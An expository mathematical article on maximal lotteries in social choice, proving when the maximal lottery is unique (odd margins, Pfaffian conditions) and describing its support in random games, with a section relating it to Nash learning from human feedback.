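# Uniqueness and support of maximal lotteries and the bipartisan set

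## Preference matrices, maximal lotteries and the game behind them

A maximal lottery is a way to choose among several options when voters disagree. It is a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats, on average, when voters compare a draw from each. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it independently in 1984. Others have since rediscovered it. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, reports that political scientists named it the game theory procedure and machine-learning researchers named it the von Neumann winner, and shows that the same mathematics describes competing species and certain quantum particles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies it with the goal of Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models.

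Every collection of pairwise votes has at least one maximal lottery. It is harder to determine whether there is only one, and which options receive positive probability. A small example election makes both questions easier to follow.

### Five voters and a cycle

In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker illustrate their definitions with a five-voter election small enough to solve by hand. Two voters prefer *a* to *b* to *c*, two prefer *b* to *c* to *a*, and one prefers *c* to *a* to *b*.

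Three of the five voters put *a* above *b*, so *a* beats *b* by a margin of 3 − 2 = 1. Four put *b* above *c*, a margin of 3, and three put *c* above *a*, a margin of 1. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter ranks the options from best to worst. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons.

The entry in row x and column y of the margin matrix M, written M(x, y), is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x.

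| | column *a* | column *b* | column *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| row *a* | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| row *b* | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| row *c* | 1 | −3 | 0 |

A win for *a* over *b* is an equal loss for *b* to *a*, so each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Such a matrix is called skew-symmetric (Mᵀ = −M). Some authors divide every entry by the number of voters, which turns the margins 1 and 3 into 1/5 and 3/5. This scales every entry equally, so it doesn't change which lotteries are maximal.

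A lottery p gives each option a probability, and its support is the set of options whose probability is above zero. To compare p with another lottery q, draw one option from each and look up the margin between them. The average result is the expected margin:

pᵀMq = the sum, over all pairs x and y, of p(x) · M(x, y) · q(y).

The lottery p is maximal if this number is at least 0 for every lottery q. It is enough to test p against single options, because the margin against a lottery is a weighted average of the margins against the options in it. So p is maximal exactly when pᵀM ≥ 0, where the inequality holds for every entry.

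For the five voters this gives three conditions:

- against *a*: p(*c*) − p(*b*) ≥ 0
- against *b*: p(*a*) − 3p(*c*) ≥ 0
- against *c*: 3p(*b*) − p(*a*) ≥ 0

Together, these inequalities give p(*a*) ≥ 3p(*c*) ≥ 3p(*b*) ≥ p(*a*). The chain starts and ends with p(*a*), so p(*a*) = 3p(*b*) = 3p(*c*). The probabilities sum to 1, so the only possibility is (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

Although *a*'s only victory is by a single vote, it gets the most probability because of the condition against *b*. An opponent who plays *b* loses one vote whenever the lottery produces *a* and gains three whenever it produces *c*, so *a* must be three times as likely as *c* to keep the opponent from gaining on average. More generally, in a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

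More obvious lotteries are not maximal. Giving each alternative probability 1/3 loses to *b* by 2/3 of a vote on average. Choosing a random voter's favourite gives (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which loses to *a* by 1/5 of a vote on average. The equal lottery would be maximal if only the direction of each majority counted, not its size. The bipartisan set is the support of the lottery computed in that way.

### The game

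The same matrix describes a two-player game. Each player secretly picks an option. If the first picks x and the second picks y, the second pays the first M(x, y), where a negative amount means the first pays the second. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also symmetric, because M is skew-symmetric and so neither player has an advantage. A player who randomises is using a mixed strategy, which is a lottery over the options.

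A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, a pair is an equilibrium exactly when each player's strategy maximizes that player's guaranteed payoff. If the game is also symmetric, both players have the same set of such strategies, so we can refer to an equilibrium strategy without specifying the player.

The value of the game is the best payoff that a player can guarantee, and here it is 0. Half of this claim, that no strategy can guarantee more than 0, needs no theorem. Whatever strategy p the first player chooses, the second can copy it, and the payoff is then pᵀMp = 0 because the terms for (x, y) and (y, x) cancel.

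The harder half is that some strategy guarantees 0 even when its user has to commit first, without knowing what there is to copy. With single options this can be impossible. In the five-voter game *a* risks losing 1, *b* risks losing 1 and *c* risks losing 3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 supplies what is missing. As long as players may randomise, committing first costs nothing:

max over p of (min over q of pᵀMq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀMq).

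Brandt gives a short argument that this common number, v, must be 0. Because M is skew-symmetric, pᵀMq = −qᵀMp, so the right-hand side is the left-hand side with the players' roles exchanged and the sign flipped. Hence v = −v, and v = 0. Any p that attains the maximum on the left then satisfies pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every q, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. So a maximal lottery always exists, whether or not there is a cycle, and a standard linear program will find one.

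If two lotteries satisfy the conditions pᵀM ≥ 0, so does every weighted average of them. There is therefore either one maximal lottery or infinitely many.

If an option x beats every other option, it is a Condorcet winner, and the only maximal lottery gives it probability 1. This lottery is maximal because x never loses. Any other lottery ties with x when it produces x and loses otherwise, so its expected margin against x is negative and it is not maximal. In the example, if the fifth voter moves *a* above *c*, then *a* beats both rivals by three votes to two, and the maximal lottery changes from (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) to *a* with probability 1.

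How often a maximal lottery has to randomise depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulations with 15 voters and a spatial model of preferences, which is common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options, but in only 59% with 50.

### What an option earns against an equilibrium

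Each of the three options earns exactly 0 against (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). This is an instance of complementary slackness, the general rule that *every option that has positive probability in some equilibrium strategy earns exactly 0 against any equilibrium strategy*, even if the two strategies differ.

To prove this, let p and q be maximal lotteries. Then pᵀMq ≥ 0 because p is maximal, and qᵀMp ≥ 0 because q is maximal. Since qᵀMp = −pᵀMq, both are 0. We can write pᵀMq as a sum over the options y in the support of q, where each term is q(y) times the entry of pᵀM in column y. Each q(y) is positive and each entry is at least 0, so the sum can be 0 only if all of these entries are 0.

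The rule is most useful for excluding options. If a fourth option *d* is added to the election and all five voters rank it last, the lottery (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) with nothing on *d* is still maximal, and an opponent who plays *d* against it loses by 5. So no equilibrium of the enlarged game can use *d*, and we can conclude this without looking for any other equilibria.

Conversely, an option that earns exactly 0 against *every* equilibrium strategy has positive probability in at least one of them. This is Raghavan's equalizer theorem (1994), which Brandl (2016) uses in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. So if a maximal lottery leaves out an option that earns 0 against it, that lottery is not the only one. If it were, the option would earn 0 against every equilibrium strategy, and by the theorem a second equilibrium strategy would give it positive probability.

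### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers shape the behaviour of language models partly by asking people which of two responses they prefer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model that gives each response a single score, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Single scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences, so no reward model can reproduce the majorities of the five voters. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed working directly from the comparisons. Its preference model takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), which can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. A policy is a language model treated as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability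 distribution over responses. Two policies play against each other, and each one's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains towards the policy whose lowest payoff against any rival is as high as possible.

This is the earlier game with its payoffs shifted and rescaled. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) writes the payoff as M(y, y′) = 2P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1. Since P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) sum to 1, M(y, y′) is the first minus the second, which is a margin, and the matrix is skew-symmetric. The five voters give probabilities of 3/5, 4/5 and 3/5 around the cycle, so the margins are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, the old ones divided by five. Doubling a payoff and subtracting 1 does not change which policy has the best worst case, and winning at least half the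 time against every rival is the same as having an expected margin of at least 0. So for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states. In practice, developers add a penalty for departing from a reference model, which changes the game and gives it exactly one equilibrium.

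An example from Munos and colleagues shows the effect of changing the target. Their population has three types of people, each with one strict preference and otherwise indifferent, and the three preferences form a cycle: y₂ over y₁, y₁ over y₃, y₃ over y₂. The types make up 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2 of the population respectively, for small ε, and the margins equal those shares. Each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so y₁ and y₂ each get 1/3 + ε/2 and y₃ gets 1/3 − ε. As ε increases through zero, the equilibrium changes only slightly, but the response with the highest fitted reward switches from y₂ to y₁, and so does a policy trained to maximise reward.

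In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove the link to maximal lotteries, counting each indifferent person as half a vote for each side, and test it on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model for its favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population whose preferences among red, green and blue form an evenly balanced cycle. After training with the self-play algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, the model gave each colour about 33% of the time, which is the maximal lottery. After RLHF, it answered green with probability 1. The experiment used one prompt and three one-word answers, a setting where the theory is already exact, so the result is reassuring about the algorithm but weak evidence about open-ended text.

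Each of these cycles has only one equilibrium. If people split exactly evenly between two responses, however, both margins are 0 and every lottery over the two is maximal, so a policy can always give the first response, always give the second, or mix them in any proportion. None of these policies beats another, but a user would immediately notice the difference. Halpern and colleagues remark that a generic margin matrix has a single maximal lottery while degenerate ties can produce several, and an odd number of voters with strict rankings is enough to guarantee just one. The remaining questions are when exactly the maximal lottery is unique and, when there are many, which one training produces.

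## Why an odd number of voters gives exactly one maximal lottery

Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1997) proved in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* that a finite symmetric zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium strategy if every off-diagonal entry of its payoff matrix is an odd integer. An odd number of voters with strict rankings always produces such a matrix, so there is exactly one maximal lottery.

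To see why the margins are odd, suppose that k of n voters prefer x to y. The other n − k prefer y to x, so

M(x, y) = k − (n − k) = 2k − n.

Since 2k is even, the margin is odd whenever n is odd. The margins in the five-voter election were 1, 3 and 1, and the only other possible size with five voters is 5.

Each voter must take a side on every pair but need not have a consistent ranking. The choices may be cyclic, because only the counts enter the matrix. Brandt describes the result as also covering pairwise shares that are fractions with odd denominators, such as 3/5 or 4/7. The denominators can differ from pair to pair, as they do when some pairs have more annotators than others. Multiplying the matrix by the least common multiple of the denominators, which is also odd, turns every margin into an odd integer without changing the equilibria.

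An odd margin cannot be 0, so no pair ties. But with four or more options, there can be infinitely many maximal lotteries even without ties, so the proof has to use the fact that the margins are odd.

### The proof

The idea is to turn the inequalities that define a maximal lottery into equations, and then to count the solutions.

Let E be the set of all options that have positive probability in at least one maximal lottery, which economists call the essential set. For each option in E, take a maximal lottery that uses it, then average these lotteries. An average of maximal lotteries is maximal, so there is a maximal lottery that gives positive probability to every option in E. By complementary slackness, every option in E earns exactly 0 against any maximal lottery. Write M_E for the matrix that keeps only the rows and columns of M that belong to E. A maximal lottery p has no probability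 outside E, so we can treat it as a list of probabilities for the options in E, and it satisfies

M_E p = 0.

So far the argument holds for any margins. Oddness comes in when we ask how many solutions this equation has.

*Any even-sized set of options has an invertible margin matrix.* If S is a set of k options and k is even, the entry in row x and column y of M_S² is the sum of M(x, z) · M(z, y) over all z in S. A term is 0 if z equals x or y, because the diagonal of M is 0. Every other term is a product of two odd numbers, so it is odd. If x and y are different, there are k − 2 odd terms, and their sum is even because k − 2 is even. If x and y are the same, there are k − 1 odd terms, and their sum is odd.

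So the product has odd numbers on its diagonal and even numbers everywhere else. If we reduce it modulo 2, keeping only each entry's remainder after division by 2, we get the identity matrix. We calculate a determinant by multiplying, adding and subtracting entries, so its parity depends only on theirs. The identity matrix has determinant 1, so the determinant of the product is odd. That determinant is also the square of det(M_S), so det(M_S) is odd. It is therefore not 0, and M_S is invertible.

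*E has an odd number of options, and the solutions form a line.* If E had an even number of options, M_E would be invertible and the only solution of M_E p = 0 would be p = 0, which is not a lottery. But a maximal lottery always exists, so E must have odd size. Removing any one option from E leaves an even number of options, whose matrix is invertible, so M_E has rank at least |E| − 1. The rank cannot be |E|, because a maximal lottery is a nonzero solution. The solutions therefore form a line through the origin. Every solution is a multiple of that maximal lottery, and only the lottery itself has entries that sum to 1, so it is the only maximal lottery.

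In the five-voter election, any two of the three equations imply the third, and the solutions are the multiples of (3, 1, 1).

Adding 1 to every entry of the matrix shortens the proof of uniqueness further. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024) does this for tournaments, which record only who beats whom in each pair and allow no ties. The entries 1, 0 and −1 become 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The diagonal entries are then 1 and all the others are even, so the matrix is the identity modulo 2 whether its size is odd or even.

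This argument works for any odd margins. Let J be the matrix whose entries are all 1. If M_E p = 0 and the probabilities in p sum to 1, then every entry of (M_E + J)p is 1. The matrix M_E + J has an odd determinant, so only one p can satisfy this equation.

### Odd supports and odd weights

The same equation restricts what the unique lottery can look like. Its coefficients are integers, so the probabilities are fractions. Write them over a common denominator as p(x) = w(x)/q, where w(x) and q are whole numbers with no factor common to all of them. The row of the equation that belongs to x then has the form

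w(x) + (even multiples of the other weights) = q.

So every weight w(x) has the same parity as q. If q were even, all the weights would be even too, and 2 would be a common factor. So q is odd, and so is every weight. The weights add up to q, and an even number of odd numbers cannot have an odd sum, so the number of options in the support is odd.

The lottery (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) passes both checks, since it has three options with weights 3, 1 and 1 over a denominator of 5. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) has an example where a change of preferences moves the unique maximal lottery from these probabilities to (1/5, 1/5, 3/5), which has the same weights in a different order. Choosing a random voter's favourite in the five-voter election gave (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which cannot be the maximal lottery of any odd electorate because two of its weights are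 even. An even split between two options is also impossible for an odd electorate.

The equalizer theorem implies that every option left out of a unique maximal lottery strictly loses to it. An equilibrium with this property is called quasi-strict. For odd margins, Thananopavarn's argument gives the same result without the theorem. If a left-out option earned exactly 0 against the lottery, it would satisfy the same equations as the options in the lottery, so its weight would be odd and could not be 0. Laslier and Laslier (2018) state the property for tournaments in *Reinforcement learning from comparisons*.

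Parity says nothing about the size of each weight. For that we need the Pfaffian, a polynomial in the entries of an even-sized skew-symmetric matrix whose square is the determinant. For two options it is simply the margin between them. For four options, numbered 1 to 4, it is

M(1, 2) · M(3, 4) − M(1, 3) · M(2, 4) + M(1, 4) · M(2, 3),

with one product for each way to divide the four into pairs. The probability of an option x in E is proportional to the absolute value of the Pfaffian of M_E after we delete the row and column of x. An even number of options remains, so the determinant is odd. The Pfaffian is an integer whose square is that determinant, so it is odd too.

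In the five-voter election, deleting *a* leaves the margin of 3 between *b* and *c*. Deleting *b* or *c* leaves a margin of size 1, so the weights of *a*, *b* and *c* are 3:1:1. This deletion method generalizes the earlier rule that each option in a three-way cycle gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two.

A five-option game from Thananopavarn needs the longer formula. It starts from rock, paper, scissors and replaces one of the three moves with another game of rock, paper, scissors. The three new moves, x₁, x₂ and x₃, form a cycle among themselves. All three beat y, y beats z, and z beats all three. The players should treat the trio as a single move, choose it a third of the time, and divide that third equally among x₁, x₂ and x₃. The probabilities are then 1/9 for each of the three and 1/3 each for y and z, in the ratio 1:1:1:3:3.

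The Pfaffians give the same result. Deleting y leaves x₁, x₂, x₃ and z, and the formula gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. Deleting x₁ leaves x₂, x₃, y and z, and the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The weights sum to 9, which is odd, as required.

Brandl shows that if a symmetric zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium, its support has odd size, whether or not the payoffs are odd integers. Let S be the support of the unique equilibrium p, and let M_S be the payoff matrix restricted to S. Because p is unique, every option outside S strictly loses to it. Suppose M_S v = 0 had a solution v that was not a multiple of p. We could then move p slightly in the direction of v and rescale to get a second equilibrium, since every option in S would still have positive probability and payoff 0, and every option outside S would still lose. So the solutions are exactly the multiples of p, and M_S has rank |S| − 1. The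 rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even, so |S| is odd.

Odd weights require margins that are odd or become odd after dividing by a common factor. For example, a cycle with margins 2, 4 and 6 has a unique equilibrium on three options, but its weights are 1, 2 and 3.

### From Kaplansky to Le Breton

Long before the theorem, Irving Kaplansky observed in 1945 that a symmetric zero-sum game with an even number of options cannot have a unique equilibrium that uses all of them. Fifty years later he added an exact test for the odd case, which Brandl reports. A game has a unique equilibrium that uses every option if and only if the Pfaffians obtained by deleting each option in turn alternate in sign. For *a*, *b* and *c* they are 3, −1 and 1. The test works because the solution of Mp = 0 consists of these Pfaffians with every second sign reversed. If they alternate, the reversal gives all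 the entries the same sign, and we can scale them into probabilities.

Neither result guarantees that a given game has only one equilibrium. Fisher and Ryan in 1992, and Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton in 1993, independently proved that every tournament has only one. According to Laslier and Laslier, Fisher and Ryan used linear algebra, while the other proof was a direct parity argument. The 1997 theorem extended uniqueness from margins of 1 and −1 to all odd integers. Thananopavarn proved the tournament case again in 2024, in a paper where he described the equilibria of general tournaments as "as yet unexplored". He suggests that the odd size of the support may explain why most published variants of rock, paper, scissors have an odd number of moves.

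Le Breton (2005), in *On the Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, replaced oddness with a wider condition on the remainders of integer payoffs, which Brandt describes as "based on congruencies". A condition of this type can work because the proof above uses oddness only to show that every even-sized set of options has an invertible matrix, and any other property that guarantees this is enough.

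One such property is that, for some ordering of the options and some prime number r, every margin of an earlier option over a later one leaves the same non-zero remainder when divided by r. Then, modulo r, the matrix of any even-sized set is a multiple of the matrix with 1s above the diagonal and −1s below it. That matrix has determinant 1, so the determinant of the original matrix is not divisible by r and cannot be 0. When r = 2, the property is that all margins are odd. When r = 3, it allows some mixtures of odd and even margins, such as 1, 4 and −2, which all leave a remainder of 1.

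Removing options does not change the margins among the rest, so if all margins are odd, the equilibrium is unique on every subset of the options. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) applies this result to rules that select some plausible options from each subset on offer. The paper requires that all the plausible options be best responses to one common belief about the opponent, and that they remain plausible when implausible options are discarded. For games with odd margins, the only rule that meets both requirements selects the support of the equilibrium.

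Brandl and Brandt complete their proof with a parity argument. A rule that meets the requirements always selects an odd-sized set with an equilibrium that uses every option in it. They show that if an option outside the set did at least as well against that equilibrium as the options inside, there would be an equilibrium using the whole set and the extra option. Its support would have even size, which is impossible when every subset has a unique equilibrium.

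### Even electorates, abstentions and indifference

The margin between two options has the same parity as the number of voters who prefer one to the other. If the number of voters is even and everyone takes a side on every pair, all the margins are even, so a margin can be 0. A voter who abstains entirely changes the parity of every margin, while one who skips a single comparison, or declares the two options equally good, changes the parity of that margin only.

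A single indifferent voter can be enough to allow more than one maximal lottery. Suppose that the fifth voter in the example, who prefers *c* to *a* to *b*, decides that *c* and *a* are equally good. The margin between them falls from 1 to 0, and every lottery that gives *a* at least 3/4 and *c* the rest is now maximal. Counting the indifferent voter as half a vote for each side doesn't help, because the halves cancel and the margin is still 0.

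Merging two odd electorates can even make every lottery maximal. Brandl and colleagues point out that this happens when the preferences of the two electorates are exactly opposed. For example, three voters with the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* produce a majority cycle in which each margin is 1, and their unique maximal lottery gives each option 1/3. Three voters with the reverse rankings produce the opposite cycle and have the same unique maximal lottery. But when all six vote together, every margin is 0, so every lottery is maximal.

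Still, an even electorate often has only one maximal lottery. This is true whenever every margin is twice an odd number, because halving the margins makes them all odd and leaves the equilibria unchanged. With six voters, every pair must then split 4–2 or 6–0, and with ten, 6–4, 8–2 or 10–0. If we duplicate each of the five voters in the example, the margins become 2, 6 and 2, and the lottery is still (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

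More generally, the maximal lottery is unique whenever dividing every margin by the same power of 2 gives an odd number. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) has an example with 900 voters and three options in which every pair splits 600–300. Every margin is 300, which is 4 × 75, so the maximal lottery is unique. This also follows more simply from the fact that one option is a Condorcet winner.

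If six voters split 4–2 on some pairs and 5–1 on others, the margins are 2s and 4s. Halving them gives 1s and 2s, which are not all odd, so the theorem doesn't apply. The maximal lottery may still be unique, but parity doesn't guarantee it. For arbitrary real-valued margins, the cases with more than one maximal lottery form a set of measure zero. This is less reassuring for a small committee, whose margins can take only a few values, one of which may be 0.

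When several lotteries are maximal, a voting rule has to specify which one to use, and this choice can affect the rule's other properties. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* cites an earlier result that maximal lotteries give voters a weak form of protection against manipulation by misreporting. The result needs no further assumption when the number of voters is odd, but when several lotteries are maximal it requires the tie-breaking assumption that an option may win with certainty only if no other lottery is maximal.

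Adding a voter would also guarantee uniqueness, but it is itself a way to break ties. If a seventh voter joins the two opposed groups of three, the original six votes still cancel on every pair, so the seventh voter's favourite beats both rivals by one vote. The unique maximal lottery then selects that favourite with probability 1.

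## Why almost all margins give one maximal lottery, and how many options it uses

Even when the margins are arbitrary real numbers, there can be more than one maximal lottery only if the margins satisfy at least one of a finite list of equations. This result covers cases where the parity argument does not apply because a margin is not a whole number of votes, for example when a preference model estimates that 61.3% of people would choose one response over another.

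With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and one number for each pair determines the margin matrix. So we can treat a matrix for three options as a point in three-dimensional space, and a matrix for four options as a point in six-dimensional space. A property is generic if the matrices that lack it have measure zero, just as a surface has no volume in three dimensions. If we draw the margins from any probability density, the matrix has a given generic property with probability 1.

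### The Pfaffian condition

The proof for odd margins uses oddness only to show that every even-sized set of options has an invertible matrix. The determinant of such a matrix is the square of its Pfaffian, so the matrix is invertible exactly when its Pfaffian is not 0. The same argument then shows that *if no even-sized set of options has a Pfaffian of 0, there is exactly one maximal lottery.*

For two options, the condition is M(1, 2) ≠ 0, so the options must not tie. With three options, the pairs are the only even-sized sets, so it is enough that no pair ties. With four options, there is one further condition:

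M(1, 2) · M(3, 4) − M(1, 3) · M(2, 4) + M(1, 4) · M(2, 3) ≠ 0.

Odd margins always satisfy it, because their Pfaffians are odd.

With n options there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 conditions, one for each non-empty even-sized set. Each Pfaffian is a polynomial in the margins, and none is 0 everywhere, because if the set is divided into pairs, with margins of 1 within each pair and 0 otherwise, the Pfaffian is 1 or −1. The zeros of such a polynomial have measure zero, and so does the union of the zeros of finitely many of them. For four options, the zeros form seven five-dimensional surfaces in the six-dimensional space of margins, and every matrix with more than one maximal lottery lies on at least one of these surfaces.

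The converse is false. Suppose option 1 beats each of the others by 1, option 2 beats option 3 by 1 and option 4 by 3, and option 3 beats option 4 by 2. The four-option Pfaffian is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, but option 1 is a Condorcet winner, so there is only one maximal lottery.

### Why Wilson's theorem does not settle the question

Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that almost every game has a finite, odd number of Nash equilibria. A symmetric zero-sum game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. Wilson's theorem doesn't show that almost every such game has one, because symmetric zero-sum games have measure zero among all games and could all be exceptions to the theorem.

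As Brandl points out, this does not follow. Wilson's "almost every" refers to the space of all games, where each player's payoff can vary independently for each outcome. A game between two players with four options each has 32 payoffs, but six margins determine a symmetric zero-sum game of that size. The symmetric zero-sum games therefore have measure zero among all games, and Wilson's theorem would hold even if all of them were exceptions. Some classes of games do consist entirely of exceptions, such as the games in which the payoffs are the same whatever the players do, since every pair of strategies is then an equilibrium. The Pfaffian argument avoids this problem by measuring the exceptions within the space of margin matrices.

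### Uniqueness and options that earn exactly 0

If there is only one maximal lottery, it is quasi-strict, which means that every option it leaves out strictly loses to it. Conversely, if every maximal lottery is quasi-strict, there is only one.

To prove this, suppose there is more than one. Let E be the set of options that at least one maximal lottery uses, let p be a maximal lottery that uses all of E, and let q be a different maximal lottery. By complementary slackness, every option in E earns 0 against both p and q, so it earns 0 against every point on the straight line through them. Moving along this line from q to p and beyond, at least one probability falls, because the probabilities sum to 1. So from p onward there is a first point where some option in E has probability 0 or some option outside E earns 0. This point is a maximal lottery, but it leaves out an option that earns 0 against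 it, so it is not quasi-strict.

Brandl uses this fact to give another proof of the Pfaffian condition. Suppose a maximal lottery p has support S, and an option i outside S earns 0 against it. Then p solves the equations for both S and S with i added. One of these two sets has even size, and its Pfaffian must be 0.

Brandl and Brandt call a two-player game generic if, in every subgame, a strategy that mixes k options has at most k best responses. In such a game, a maximal lottery on k options already has those k as best responses, so no other option can do equally well against it.

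The equivalence also lets us test uniqueness with one linear program and one rank calculation, without checking every even-sized set (about 537 million of them with 30 options). The linear program finds one maximal lottery p, with support S. If an option outside S has expected margin 0 against p, there are other maximal lotteries. If every option outside S has a negative expected margin against p, any other maximal lottery q can use only options in S, so it must solve M_S q = 0. In that case p is unique exactly when M_S has rank |S| − 1.

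### Small changes in the votes

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl and colleagues describe an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, and prove that the electorates with a unique maximal lottery form an open and dense set. "Dense" means that every electorate has electorates of this kind arbitrarily close to it. To find one, they choose nearby fractions with an odd common denominator. An odd number of voters can produce these fractions, so the odd-integer theorem applies.

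"Open" means that a unique maximal lottery stays unique after any sufficiently small change in the margins. The paper cites a 1950 result on zero-sum games for this, but for margin matrices we can derive it from the test above. The probabilities in a unique maximal lottery are proportional to the absolute values of Pfaffians, which change continuously with the margins. If the change is small enough, these Pfaffians keep their signs and the options outside the support still lose to the lottery. So the lottery remains unique, its probabilities change only slightly, and its support stays the same.

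When there are several maximal lotteries, a tiny change can have a large effect. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) gives an example with four options, where t is the margin of option 1 over option 2:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | t | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −t | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If t = 0, the maximal lotteries are those that give option 1 a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 and option 2 the rest. For any positive t, the only maximal lottery is (2, 1, t, 0)/(3 + t), which approaches (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) as t shrinks. If option 2 is slightly ahead instead, options 1 and 2 swap roles, as do options 3 and 4, and the lottery approaches (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0). So changing the winner of a nearly tied comparison can move option 1's probability from about 2/3 to about 1/3.

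The example also shows that counting the options in the support doesn't measure how likely each one is to be chosen. The support has three options for every positive t, but when t is small, the third is almost never chosen.

### The support in a random game

Brandl's main theorem gives the probability that each set of options is the support when the margins are random. It holds under two assumptions about their distribution. The first, regularity, is that there is a unique maximal lottery with probability 1. The second, symmetry, is that for any set of options, reversing only the margins between options in the set and options outside it gives a matrix as likely as the original.

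Independent normal margins with mean 0 satisfy both assumptions. Roberts had already proved the same formula for independent, identically distributed margins in an unpublished 2004 paper, but Brandl's theorem requires neither independence nor identical distributions.

By the theorem, each odd-sized set of options is the support with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and each even-sized set with probability 0. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ odd-sized sets, so the probabilities add up to 1.

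The five-voter election illustrates the reason. There, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. We can leave the matrix alone or reverse both margins of one option:

| Margins reversed | Result | Support |
|---|---|---|
| none | cycle | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| those of *a* | *b* beats both others | *b* |
| those of *b* | *c* beats both others | *c* |
| those of *c* | *a* beats both others | *a* |

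By symmetry, all four matrices are equally likely. Any other starting matrix without ties also produces each of the four supports once, so each support has probability 1/4.

The general proof has two steps. The first concerns a set S with an odd number k of options, considered on its own. The equation M_S v = 0 has a non-zero solution because a skew-symmetric matrix of odd size is never invertible. Reversing the margins between some of the options in S and the rest changes the signs of those options' entries in v. In the five-voter election, for example, reversing the margins of *a* turns the solution (3, 1, 1) into (−3, 1, 1). By regularity, with probability 1, v is unique up to scaling and has no zero entries. Since v and −v count as the same solution, there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ possible sign patterns, all equally likely. Only the pattern in which all signs agree gives a lottery, so the probability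 that S has a maximal lottery using all its options is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

The second step considers the other n − k options. Each one either beats this lottery or loses to it, and reversing all of an option's margins switches the result without changing the lottery. So all 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations of results are equally likely. The lottery is maximal in the full game only if every outside option loses, which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the probability from the first step gives 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, whatever the size of S.

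The first step also has a biological interpretation. *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation* (2018) studies a model of competition in which all competitors survive if and only if the equation has a solution with only positive entries. If nine species interact at random in the sense of Brandl's theorem, all nine survive with probability 1/256.

With four options, the possible supports are the four single options and the four sets of three, each with probability 1/8. So there is a Condorcet winner half the time, and the average support size is (4 · 1 + 4 · 3)/8 = 2. With n options, each option belongs to half of the odd-sized sets, so the average size is n/2. The probability of a Condorcet winner is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 11% for seven options and 2% for ten.

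*Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory* (Brandl, 2018) shows with two extreme cases that the theorem needs both assumptions. If every margin is always 0, the distribution is symmetric but every lottery is maximal. If the game is always rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is unique but its support always contains all three moves.

The formula does not extend to zero-sum games that are not symmetric. If each player has two options and the four payoffs are independent standard normal variables, the probability that both players mix their options in equilibrium is 1/3, whereas in a symmetric game with two options it is 0. For asymmetric games, random signs give a bound instead of an exact probability. *The value of random zero-sum games* (2026) uses random signs to show that, for one type of random n × n matrix, any given k rows and k columns form the support with probability less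 than 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ. Small supports are therefore very unlikely when n is large.

### The support in simulated and real electorates

Maximal lotteries in elections usually involve far fewer than half of the options. In *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, Brandt and Seedig (2016) tried to explain why theoretical results for random majorities differ so much from observations of real votes. In their simulations, the average support contained fewer than four options under various models of voter preferences, even with up to 30 options. In a random game with 30 options, the support would contain 15 on average.

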